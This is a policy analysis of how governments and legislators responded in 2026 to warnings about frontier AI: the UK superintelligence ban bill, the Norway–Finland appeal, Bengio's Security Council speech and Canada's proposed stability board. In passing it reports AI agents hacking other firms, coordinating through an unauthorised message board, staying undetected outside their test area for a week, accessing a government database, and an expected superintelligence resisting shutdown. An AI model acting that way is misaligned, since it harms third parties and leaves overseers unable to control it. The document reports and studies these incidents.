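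Bengio had been making these warnings for years, and The Canadian Press notes that they faded from the headlines as Canada and other countries turned to AI's economic benefits. Solomon himself had pressed Canadian companies to adopt AI faster. The warnings' age has no bearing on whether they are correct, and people working on the newest models were now making them. The action Solomon described was mostly research, which may produce a remedy later but does not restrain any developer now.

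He called the growing appetite for AI regulation a "good thing". This was a noticeable change of tone for a minister who had spent his first year in the job promoting AI, but he is not reported to have announced a bill on frontier models. A week before he spoke in Edmonton, he had responded to public anger about data centres with voluntary principles for building them.

Aidan Gomez, who was on the same panel, made the sharpest criticism of the alarm that day. He runs Cohere, a Toronto company that develops its own AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for a coordinated slowdown and asked the US government to loosen competition law so that companies could work together on safety. Gomez called the request a red flag. He said a few Silicon Valley companies should not be "setting the bar and trying to pull up the ladder behind them", and wanted a wider range of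 people to help set the rules.

Gomez also objected to figures such as a 10 per cent chance of extinction, which he described as a "gut vibe check" presented as a measurement. He is right that nobody has calculated the figure, but that makes it uncertain and doesn't show that the true figure is low. A judgement can still be worth acting on, and ministers often have to rely on expert judgement about events that have never happened.

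Gomez's point about competition is stronger. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down could also protect their lead, and a smaller rival would have good reason to want an outside body in charge. Gomez has his own interests too, since Cohere competes with the companies he was criticising and the Canadian government has promised it about $240 million in support.

Two days before Solomon and Gomez spoke, *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported a warning from David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, that slowing development would not be enough to avoid disaster. Krueger distrusted the companies' plan because he thought the proposed slowdown too weak, while Gomez distrusted it for opposite reasons. Solomon's position was compatible with either view, since he had welcomed regulation without saying what it should do.

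Calls for a larger response continued after September. At a summit in Ottawa on 24 November, Craig Scott, a law professor and former MP for the opposition New Democratic Party, called for a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Taken literally, that would mean spending more than a hundred times the maximum promised to LawZero. Scott expanded on his argument in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026), which also describes an open letter in which Bengio asked employees of frontier AI companies to consider leaving, as Coxon had already done.

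In Montreal, Solomon was also asked whether Canada would lead the creation of a global "technology stability" body, an idea Prime Minister Mark Carney had raised in an interview that week. Solomon said that Carney had discussed it with other leaders, that these conversations were not "coming out of thin air", and that no one country was trying to take credit for them.

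## September to November: calls in Westminster for a ban and a treaty

A bill to ban superintelligence was already public when Coxon resigned. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill and published it on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September, the day of Coxon's posts. At 13:17 GMT that day, before Coxon posted and apparently before Sobel had spoken, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not back the bill. Coxon therefore did not prompt the bill or the refusal, although his warning drew attention to both.

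On 9 September Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty to regulate the development of superintelligence. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back Sobel's bill and to seek an international agreement through the G20.

### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, had spent more than a year briefing parliamentarians. By July over 125 of them, including members of the devolved legislatures, had backed its call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. In June ControlAI was already asking MPs to take up its bill. Sobel announced in July, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, that he would table a bill in September. He cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and was already arguing that AI safety should be part of Britain's G20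 presidency.

Sobel had tried a narrower measure first. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes his proposal to amend a cybersecurity bill so that ministers could order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. He admits that a kill switch is useful only while somebody can still switch the system off, and he expects a superintelligence to resist.

Sobel introduced the new bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives MPs outside the government a few minutes to argue for a new law. He told MPs that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The law firm adds that private members' bills, which come from MPs or peers who are not ministers, very rarely become law.

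### What the bill would prohibit

The bill's official title is the Artificial Superintelligence Bill. Some reports use the title of ControlAI's 42-section draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The details below come from that draft, and Parliament's text could differ, although the definition that Pinsent Masons quoted after Sobel's speech is almost identical to the draft's.

The draft defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition includes no test of intelligence, so a system that outperformed every living scientist would fall outside it if it could not get past those authorities.

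It would be too late to act once such a system existed, so the draft also restricts what it calls precursors. One is computing power. Another is a set of four skills, which count when an AI system can exercise them without meaningful human direction:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring money on a scale that buys infrastructure or staff
- developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons

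The remaining precursor, automated AI research, is the part of the bill closest to Coxon's complaint about self-improving AI. The draft covers systems that shape the aims or methods of research when no person has approved those aims or methods before each important stage. An AI could lawfully write the code for an experiment a researcher had planned, but it could not choose the next experiment and run it without approval as part of a substantial programme. Anyone who intentionally did such prohibited research in Britain could go to prison for life.

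The same maximum would apply to developing superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, and to deploying or operating it. Helping to develop it would also be an offence, including through work meant to materially improve any of the four skills. Developers accused of acting intentionally could not argue in their defence that the work was for a good purpose or followed a voluntary safety code. Companies would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. On conviction, the court would also confiscate the models, data and hardware involved, and would normally have to order their destruction.

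Most of the new powers would go to the Home Secretary. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who their customers are, how much computing power they use and, where known, what for. Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system without the developer watching, a large change from the AI Security Institute's voluntary testing. If one of the four skills was approaching a level that threatened national security, the Home Secretary could also order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the company had broken no rule.

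People would be able to report offences to law enforcement through a confidential channel and would be protected from retaliation. A researcher in Coxon's position might welcome that, though Coxon had no breach to report.

The draft bill would require the government to seek a worldwide ban, with inspections and measures to get reluctant countries to join. Ministers would have to convene an international meeting at least once every six months and report to Parliament every year. They would also have to engage with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The draft leaves talks with China to the Home Secretary's discretion, even though a worldwide ban would have to include China.

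The text would need more work before Parliament could pass it. For example, the clause that sets the fine for ignoring safety precautions refers to section 13(7), which is about reviewing an assessment, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence. As written, the fine applies to no offence. A committee of MPs could fix that quickly, but would need longer to settle how broad the offences should be.

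### Why the government refused

In a brief answer on 8 September, the government said it did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was "exploring" targeted action on risks to national security, according to Figueiredo. The government is not reported to have named a measure, so this could mean anything from compulsory incident reporting to a version of Sobel's kill switch.

Ministers had explained their position at more length in January, when Starmer was prime minister. One told the House of Lords that people still disagreed about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can build it, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Three days later, when peers debated a moratorium, the minister replied that Britain's resilience depended on "our being competitive in an AI-enabled world". Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that the minister then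 listed the government's investments in start-ups, data centres and skills. On this view, a country that holds back has less say over how others build the technology.

Sobel, who called AI "the crucial technology of the 21st century" in his speech, could reply that he wants Britain to compete in everything short of superintelligence. But ControlAI's draft makes this hard to promise, because a company that trained a model to be better at finding software flaws, as cybersecurity firms want, might well also improve the model's ability to break into systems. The government's objection is therefore stronger against the draft than against the idea of a ban.

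The refusal was awkward because Labour's 2024 manifesto had pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Sobel quoted this pledge in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), and blamed "competing priorities" for the lack of a bill more than a year after the election. Westminster Brief records that, in the January exchange, a peer complained that the government had not even published the consultation it had promised. The minister answered that existing regulators covered most AI systems, and mentioned guidance on data protection and a scheme for testing medical devices.

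Neither example has much to do with companies that develop frontier models. When peers asked about AI in July 2026, a minister offered a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief. The manifesto had promised to regulate powerful models, not to ban superintelligence, so the government could reject Sobel's bill without breaking that promise. But more than two years after the election, it had still not introduced the promised law.

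### The letter of 11 September

The letter, published by ControlAI, came three days after the resignation. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, among the signatories. The Labour left-winger John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and the former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster all signed.

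They asked Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing". The phrase suggests starting with the countries that agree and adding others later, rather than waiting for every G20 member. The 70 signatories are a small minority of Parliament, which has 650 MPs and several hundred peers. ControlAI had collected 125 names for its earlier statement, but those signatories called only for binding regulation, which is easier to support than a ban.

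The government repeated that it did not support the bill, but it was more receptive on the G20. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 22 September Burnham was promising to use the presidency to broker a global agreement on AI. The letter's signatories had asked for this, but Sobel had also asked for it in July, so the timing alone cannot show whether the letter influenced Burnham.

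### Darren Jones's treaty

Darren Jones made his proposal in direct response to the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger. He wrote to Burnham, UN secretary-general António Guterres and OECD head Mathias Cormann. According to AJ Bell, he told them that some people feared the end of humanity and others saw "marketing hype", but that governments had to step in either way. He asked for a multinational treaty on "the regulated and safe development of superintelligence", and added that this was "not a ban on innovation or scientific endeavour".

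Sobel's treaty would forbid countries to build superintelligence, whereas Jones used the word "development", and his treaty would set the conditions for building it. Jones's treaty would need a safety standard and someone able to judge whether a developer had met it, but he proposes neither in the reported parts of his letter.

Jones's treaty and ControlAI's ban might have the same effect at first. Hubinger had just said that Anthropic had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. If the treaty required developers to show that their systems would remain under control, none could currently pass, and the treaty would work as a ban until one could. If it accepted less than that, it would allow the gamble that Coxon had described. The main difference would come after a scientific breakthrough, when Jones's treaty would let development go ahead. ControlAI's draft has no procedure for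 lifting the ban, so Parliament would have to amend or repeal the law.

Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, takes a position between a permanent ban and a treaty that assumes the problem can be solved. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, he recalls signing a 2025 statement that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public consents and scientists agree that it is safe. That seems more sensible than either alternative, though people would argue for years about what counts as scientific agreement.

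### Whether a British ban would matter

ControlAI's draft applies only to work carried out in the United Kingdom, so it would not restrain what Anthropic and OpenAI do in the United States. Work counts as British if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps takes place there, and managers abroad who direct that work are also liable. Among the leading developers, Google DeepMind has the most to lose because its headquarters are in London. Google would have to keep its London staff away from automated AI research or move them. If it moved them, Britain would lose researchers and tax revenue, and the research would continue elsewhere.

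Supporters of the ban mostly accept this. Sobel conceded in July that his bill might not deliver an international agreement on its own, and Browne presents a domestic ban as the first step towards a coalition. Browne expects other countries to join on the grounds that no state benefits from a technology that nobody can control. This argument holds if governments believe that nobody can control it, but a government that thinks its own companies might be able to control it has a reason to race, and so does one that expects its rivals to cheat. Coxon had described the same reasoning among Anthropic's staff.

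On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar ban in the United States. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and set prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. A British law would not bring the United States or China on board, and *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), written for the think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain can lead on international guardrails through the G20 but needs the support of both countries.

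A domestic law could still give negotiators more practical help. Any treaty would need inspectors and a way to tell who is using large amounts of computing power, and these are hard to design on paper. Fortune (2026) reports that in the July incident an agent had been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realised. If a developer can miss that in its own systems, a foreign inspectorate could miss much more. A country that had already run inspections and a register of computing power would know which methods work and could share them with others. Britain could set up both without introducing life sentences, and perhaps without a ban.

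### Whether a law can define superintelligence

Sobel has proposed two definitions. His kill-switch amendment described systems that could compromise national security by themselves, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". The new bill drops international stability and uses the test of whether a system could overcome the British authorities. This change lends some support to the minister's statement in January that the definition was unsettled.

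The American bill shows how a ban's definition can go wrong. It covers any system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and any that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. AI already exceeds human ability at many cognitive tasks, so a court would have to decide how many are enough. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the American libertarian magazine Reason, argues that by the sponsors' own account, systems already in use have the traits the bill would ban. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders' office lends this some support, since it lists unauthorised cyberattacks as a dangerous capability and AI agents had already carried some out that summer.

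ControlAI's definition avoids part of this problem because neutralising the army would take far more capability than breaking into one company's servers. But nobody can test directly whether a system could defeat a state, so a prosecutor would have to rely on experts' predictions. It is also unclear whether a model that could disable police computers for a day would count as rendering the police "ineffective".

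The four skills are easier to measure, and testers already measure some of them. The difficulty is the word "material". An improvement is material if a qualified evaluator would call it a meaningful increase, and frontier models usually get better at breaking into systems with each generation. Under the draft, a material improvement creates a presumption that the developer ran a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping to develop it. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk or went ahead unreasonably. Even so, a cautious company would probably stop training general-purpose frontier models in Britain.

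Courts regularly apply loose standards such as recklessness, so imprecision alone doesn't make a ban unworkable. But the Home Secretary's regulations, more than the definition in the bill, would determine what companies could do, and MPs would have to vote on the bill before knowing how far that power extended.

### The human rights committee's different bill

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, also called for AI legislation. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Sobel, said that no country's current laws on AI were "fit for purpose" and asked for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers.

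The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) reports on a long-running inquiry into discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. Despite the shared chairman and the timing, it was not a response to Coxon or another form of the superintelligence ban. Its examples include sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause. The committee also objected that large developers can pass liability on to the smaller organisations that use their systems.

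A law like this would help people whom AI is already harming. It could also give Britain a regulator that Parliament might later put in charge of frontier models. But it would mainly regulate AI's effects on individuals' rights, and a company automating its own research may not affect anyone's rights until something goes badly wrong. The government had two months to respond.

### 13 November

Stan gave 13 November as the date for the bill's second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, but the debate did not take place. According to UK Parliament, Sobel's bill was not among the 22 private members' bills listed for second reading that Friday. An MP can postpone a bill, and Sobel may have done so.

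A place near the bottom of the list would probably not have helped. On Fridays, MPs usually have time to debate only the first bill or two. When time runs out, the clerk reads the remaining titles, and a single MP can block a bill by calling "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) shows this happening to a bill on ticket sales, which moved to the following Friday, and to one on abusive lawsuits, which moved to December. Without government support, a bill can be postponed repeatedly until the session ends.

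Ben Lake, of the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, secured a backbench debate for 19 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes it as the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber. Lake wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems and restrictions on what he called runaway machine intelligence. In a statement beforehand, he cited "one engineer who recently left Anthropic", evidently Coxon, who had warned of an existential threat within the decade.

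## September: other governments and the United Nations

On 16 September Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the news agency NTB that he was in close contact with colleagues abroad about how to respond politically to the warnings about AI. Five days later he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published an appeal for control of frontier models, which leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed. This is the clearest link between the warnings from inside Anthropic and the actions of a government other than Britain's or Canada's, though the link to Coxon is indirect.

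Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), which carried the interview, gives Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk as background but does not mention Coxon, whose resignation had prompted Hubinger to post. Støre pointed to the heads of three large American AI companies, who were now warning about their own firms' work. He said governments would have intervened if three arms industry executives had said they were losing control of their products. Coxon may have added to the pressure on Støre, but the reason Støre gave did not depend on Coxon's resignation.

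### Brussels, Beijing and the UN secretariat

The European Commission is not known to have commented on Coxon. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the appeal. By October, the Commission's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the investigation concerns the incidents in which the companies' agents hacked other firms. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes it as the first real trial of the EU's AI Act. The AI Office was therefore acting on break-ins, which leave evidence, rather than on a forecast.

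The Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission could not fine developers for breaches until 2 August 2026, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Constantin reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. One likely difficulty is that it governs models that companies put on the European market, whereas the hacks happened during the companies' own tests.

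On 14 September, China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Guo was responding to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and xAI head Elon Musk, who had all called over the weekend for AI companies to slow down. Amodei had also argued that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security, which probably explains Guo's complaint about confrontation. Coxon made no such argument in his resignation posts as reported, and Guo's reported remarks do not mention him.

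A few days before the UN General Assembly session opened, Secretary-General António Guterres named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), which reports this, does not connect the remark with Coxon. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026), an Associated Press story from 10 September, lists Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, among its subjects. He may have been one of the first UN officials to comment, but it is unclear what he said, and he may have been speaking about AI in general.

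### The appeal of 21 September

Støre and Stubb published their appeal on Monday 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, though some Canadian coverage dates it to the Tuesday. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text. Eighteen other countries joined Norway and Finland: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a total of 21 countries, so another may have joined by the next day.

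Britain did not sign, and neither did the United States, China, France, Japan or India. The British government has given no known reason. Burnham told the General Assembly that week that he would seek a single set of global principles through the G20, so he may have preferred a process that he would chair. Britain was also still in its dispute over early access to American models, and signing might have irritated the White House. Both explanations are guesses, but a disagreement about the aim seems unlikely. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to cooperate on AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

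The signatories want companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution", which could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

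The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes this as a call for "binding safety measures", but the leaders' wording is weaker. They use the word "mandatory" only in their request to companies, and they do not say that a law should impose the tests. A company that makes a test mandatory in its own protocol can later remove it, as Anthropic did in February with its pledge to halt development.

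The leaders also commit to very little. They promise no legislation or money and set no deadline, even for exploring the new institution. They do not call for a ban, a pause or a limit on training, and they never mention superintelligence, self-improving AI or extinction. They leave "frontier" and "capability thresholds" undefined. These omissions probably made it easier to get Germany, Kazakhstan and Kenya to sign the same text.

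The passage on thresholds comes closest to what worried Coxon. If developers had to report what their unreleased models can do, an institution that acted on capabilities, unlike pre-deployment testing, could catch a company using such a model to build its successor. If states agreed on a threshold for automated AI research and a company's internal model passed it, the company would notify the institution, inspectors would check the result, and governments would meet before the next round of training. But the meeting would restrain nobody unless the governments had already agreed what to do, and the appeal leaves that open.

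The leaders give two reasons for acting now. The first, a reference to the summer's security incidents, is that AI systems had recently got around safeguards and into real-world computers. The second is that "leading scientists and executives" were warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The phrase "leading scientists and executives" fits Amodei, Altman and Bengio better than it fits Coxon, who is 27.

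### What other leaders told the UN

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in that week's General Debate, compared with five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects remarks from governments outside the Western AI powers and China. None of the remarks it quotes mentions Coxon. Most are about who will benefit from AI and who will write the rules.

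| Country | Speaker and date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, 22 September | Called a common legal framework "long overdue" and urged a UN convention on AI |
| Japan | Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, 22 September | Pointed to the Hiroshima AI Process, an existing set of principles, and said Japan would host an AI summit |
| South Korea | President Lee Jae Myung, 22 September | Proposed a global hub so that every country shares in AI's benefits |
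| Pakistan | Foreign minister Ishaq Dar, 23 September | Took calls to slow down seriously, but "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" |
| Argentina | President Javier Milei, 23 September | Promised "to not regulate preemptively" |
| Nigeria | Vice President Kashim Shettima, 24 September | "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" |
| Barbados | Prime Minister Mia Mottley, 24 September | Wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules |
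| India | External affairs minister S. Jaishankar, September | Defended each nation's right to develop its own models |

Erdoğan went further than the appeal his foreign minister had signed, because a convention would be a treaty. Milei and Shettima were closer to Washington's position, so the United States was not alone in resisting rules based on risk. It was, however, the only one of these countries that could obstruct them by itself.

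Dar made the most difficult objection for supporters of a slowdown. If the leading companies and countries agree to hold back, those without a frontier model may never get one, and will remain customers of those who have one. Aidan Gomez had made a similar complaint in Montreal on behalf of smaller companies. The signatories of the Norwegian-Finnish appeal had tried to anticipate it by promising not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. But access to the benefits does not bring a say over the technology, and the June shutdown had shown how easily such access can be lost.

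### Bengio at the Security Council

On 23 September Yoshua Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. France had called the meeting, and its foreign minister chaired it. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face also spoke, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports the briefing alongside warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves. Coxon's main subject had therefore reached the Council, whether or not anyone there named him.

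France justified bringing AI to the Security Council by arguing that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. The Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, whereas the General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations. But any of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States, can veto a resolution, and none of the five had signed the appeal two days earlier.

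*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* called for much more than the 20 countries had. Bengio wanted developers to show independent experts that a system is "safe to train and safe to deploy". They would need liability insurance and licences, as companies in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy need licences. They would also have to report all security incidents through a shared mechanism, using a common definition. He also asked governments to work together on AI that is safe by design, which is the aim of his non-profit, LawZero.

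A check before training would apply even to models that a company never releases, so it would deal with recursive self-improvement better than pre-deployment testing does. It would also be harder to carry out, because testers would have only the developer's plans and the results from smaller models, with no finished model to experiment on. Under a strict licensing system, a developer that could not make a convincing case from this evidence would have to wait.

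Insurance would instead give developers a financial reason to prevent attacks, because an insurer that expects to pay for damage to hacked companies will charge a careless developer more. This works for incidents like those of the summer, but does little to reduce the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

Bengio also rejected the companies' defence that competition gives them no choice. He called the race "the product of choices" and said that companies that say they would slow down if they could are able to. Each company can slow down, but one that does so alone may fall behind, which was the reasoning Coxon had described at Anthropic. Bengio seemed to accept this in practice, since he told the Council not to count on the companies and asked governments to act.

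Bengio knew that some listeners suspected a marketing stunt, and answered that many independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour of AI agents. There was good evidence for this. As the General Assembly opened, the UN's scientific panel on AI had described how the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through an unauthorised message board. On the day Bengio spoke, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. These cases show that developers have temporarily lost control of agents. They are weaker evidence for a permanent loss of control, and Bengio himself called the future "uncertain and debated".

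### The American refusal

Donald Trump had already called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on 14 September, the Associated Press reported. Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, wrote the same day that Trump had largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, and that this put him on course for a fight with industry leaders and Congress. China's foreign ministry also complained of fear-mongering that day. The two governments whose companies lead in AI had thus described the alarm in similar terms, though Beijing's complaint was partly about American hostility to China.

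Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the same meeting, China called for shared global governance.

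The administration's two reasons, that the danger is exaggerated and that no international body should govern AI, are independent. A president who fully believed Hubinger could still refuse to let foreign inspectors into American laboratories. Better evidence of the danger would therefore count only against the first reason, and might not be enough to change the American position.

The administration objected to rules that other countries would help write and enforce. It did not object to government control itself, as its June export order on Anthropic's models had shown, and it was willing to deal directly with China on AI incidents.

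Some of this caution has a reasonable basis. Inspectors who can verify what a company is training may also learn how it trains, and some of them would come from countries with competing companies. But nuclear inspectors have handled commercial secrets for decades, so this risk is a reason to design an inspectorate carefully and does not show that one is impossible.

### What the signatories can do without the United States

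The American refusal weakens the appeal most on verification. Inspectors would need to see data centres and training records, and the most important of these are in the United States. Without the US government's consent, a new institution could verify only what companies chose to show it. Anthropic had spoken in favour of verifiable pacing, but its apparent compliance with the White House over British testing suggests that companies may cooperate only as long as the US government tolerates it.

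China is missing too. Even if every American company agreed to slow down, they would want to know what Chinese developers were doing, and an institution that included neither country could not tell them.

Incident reporting is more promising, because the victims of an AI attack can be anywhere. Australia did not need American permission to disclose what had happened to its health database. If the signatories pooled such reports, they could spot patterns that no single victim would notice, and check whether developers had disclosed everything they should. They would still depend on victims realising that an AI agent had attacked them.

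The signatories can also set conditions for selling AI in their own countries. If they all accepted the same independent test, a developer could pass once and sell in all of them, so complying would cost less and refusing would mean losing more sales. The EU is the obvious place to start because it already has a law and a regulator. Like a British testing law, a shared test would miss models that are not sold in the countries that require it.

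The Netherlands has a stronger form of leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced AI chips. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling them, the supply of new computing power would eventually shrink, including for companies that refuse to be inspected. This would do enormous harm to the Netherlands and everyone else who needs chips, and the US government would almost certainly retaliate. Nothing in the appeal suggests such a step.

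Countries have built verification systems before without waiting for every major power to join. The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions, which the UN adopted in 1996, has never entered into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it. Its monitoring stations operate anyway and have detected North Korea's tests. This precedent is encouraging for building similar institutions, but AI training would be harder to detect because, unlike an underground explosion, it does not produce seismic waves that can be measured thousands of kilometres away.

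On 9 November, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies took a first step in Paris. They pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that Stubb joined by video. The pledge included the companies, which the September appeal had addressed but not included.

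## September to November: Canada's proposal for an international safety organization

Canada signed the Paris pledge of 9 November, but its prime minister, Mark Carney, also wanted a permanent organisation. On 14 September, six days after Coxon resigned, he told Bloomberg News that the world needed a "technology stability board" to help oversee AI. *Carney Calls for Global Tech Body to Boost AI Guardrails* (Platt and Dobby, 2026) reports that he modelled the idea on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Carney did not mention Coxon in his reported remarks, and the idea was already about three months old.

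### The idea's origins in June

On 14 June, two days after the US order that shut down Anthropic's newest models, Carney told reporters in Ireland that the episode showed the danger of "over-reliance on certain models". He added that "Nobody's done anything wrong" (Stan, 2026, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis, warns of AI*). Central bankers tend to think the same way about banks, which can each behave sensibly and still be fragile as a group.

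Three days later, the G7 leaders met the heads of several AI companies. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* that OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a forum where countries could set standards together, and that Carney compared it to the FSB. Both details come from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who had an interest in crediting his company. If he is right, a company the board would oversee helped to suggest the idea.

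Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis reportedly wanted the United States to lead any such effort, and Carney reportedly said it could. By September, American leadership looked much less likely, as President Trump was dismissing calls for AI guardrails and attacking Amodei for urging a slowdown.

Carney also expected the board to lead to "greater value creation". At an event in Toronto, Dave McKay, the head of Royal Bank of Canada, gave another reason for international cooperation. He said developers were releasing their most powerful tools only selectively outside the United States, and that other countries needed these tools for their cyber defences as well as their products. On the same panel, Cohere's Aidan Gomez asked for advance testing by an independent third party that no single country or company dominated.

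### What the board would do

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, discussed AI safety with G20 countries on Friday 18 September and discussed the proposed board with his G7 counterparts the following Tuesday, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). He said the board would evaluate models before their release.

On 23 September, Solomon told reporters in Ottawa that Canada was "absolutely advocating alongside our partners". BNN Bloomberg quotes him as saying this was for "regulation on AI safety and reliability". Asked whether Canada was leading these efforts, he talked about domestic legislation, including planned rules for chatbots. The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026) reports that he did claim a "very leading" role in one respect, Canada's $150 million for Yoshua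 Bengio's work on safer AI. This was oddly modest, since his prime minister had publicly proposed the board nine days earlier. One government still has to draft a proposal, even if others may find it easier to accept when they share the credit.

Solomon described the board more fully in Vancouver on 10 November, when a reporter asked whether Canada should slow its adoption of AI. He called it an "international cooperative mechanism" that countries would use to work together on testing and evaluating models, reporting incidents and releasing models (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'*).

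He also said that Ottawa shared concerns about "what's happening at the frontier of AI". He called the alignment problem "a real concern" and described it as a system that "goes rogue and does something else". This addressed Coxon's subject more directly than Solomon's reported remarks in September, when he had said only that he took all the risks seriously. He pointed out that nobody in Canada can release an AI medical device without approval, but did not propose an approval process for frontier models. His remedy for the alignment problem was to "build better AI", by which he meant Bengio's research.

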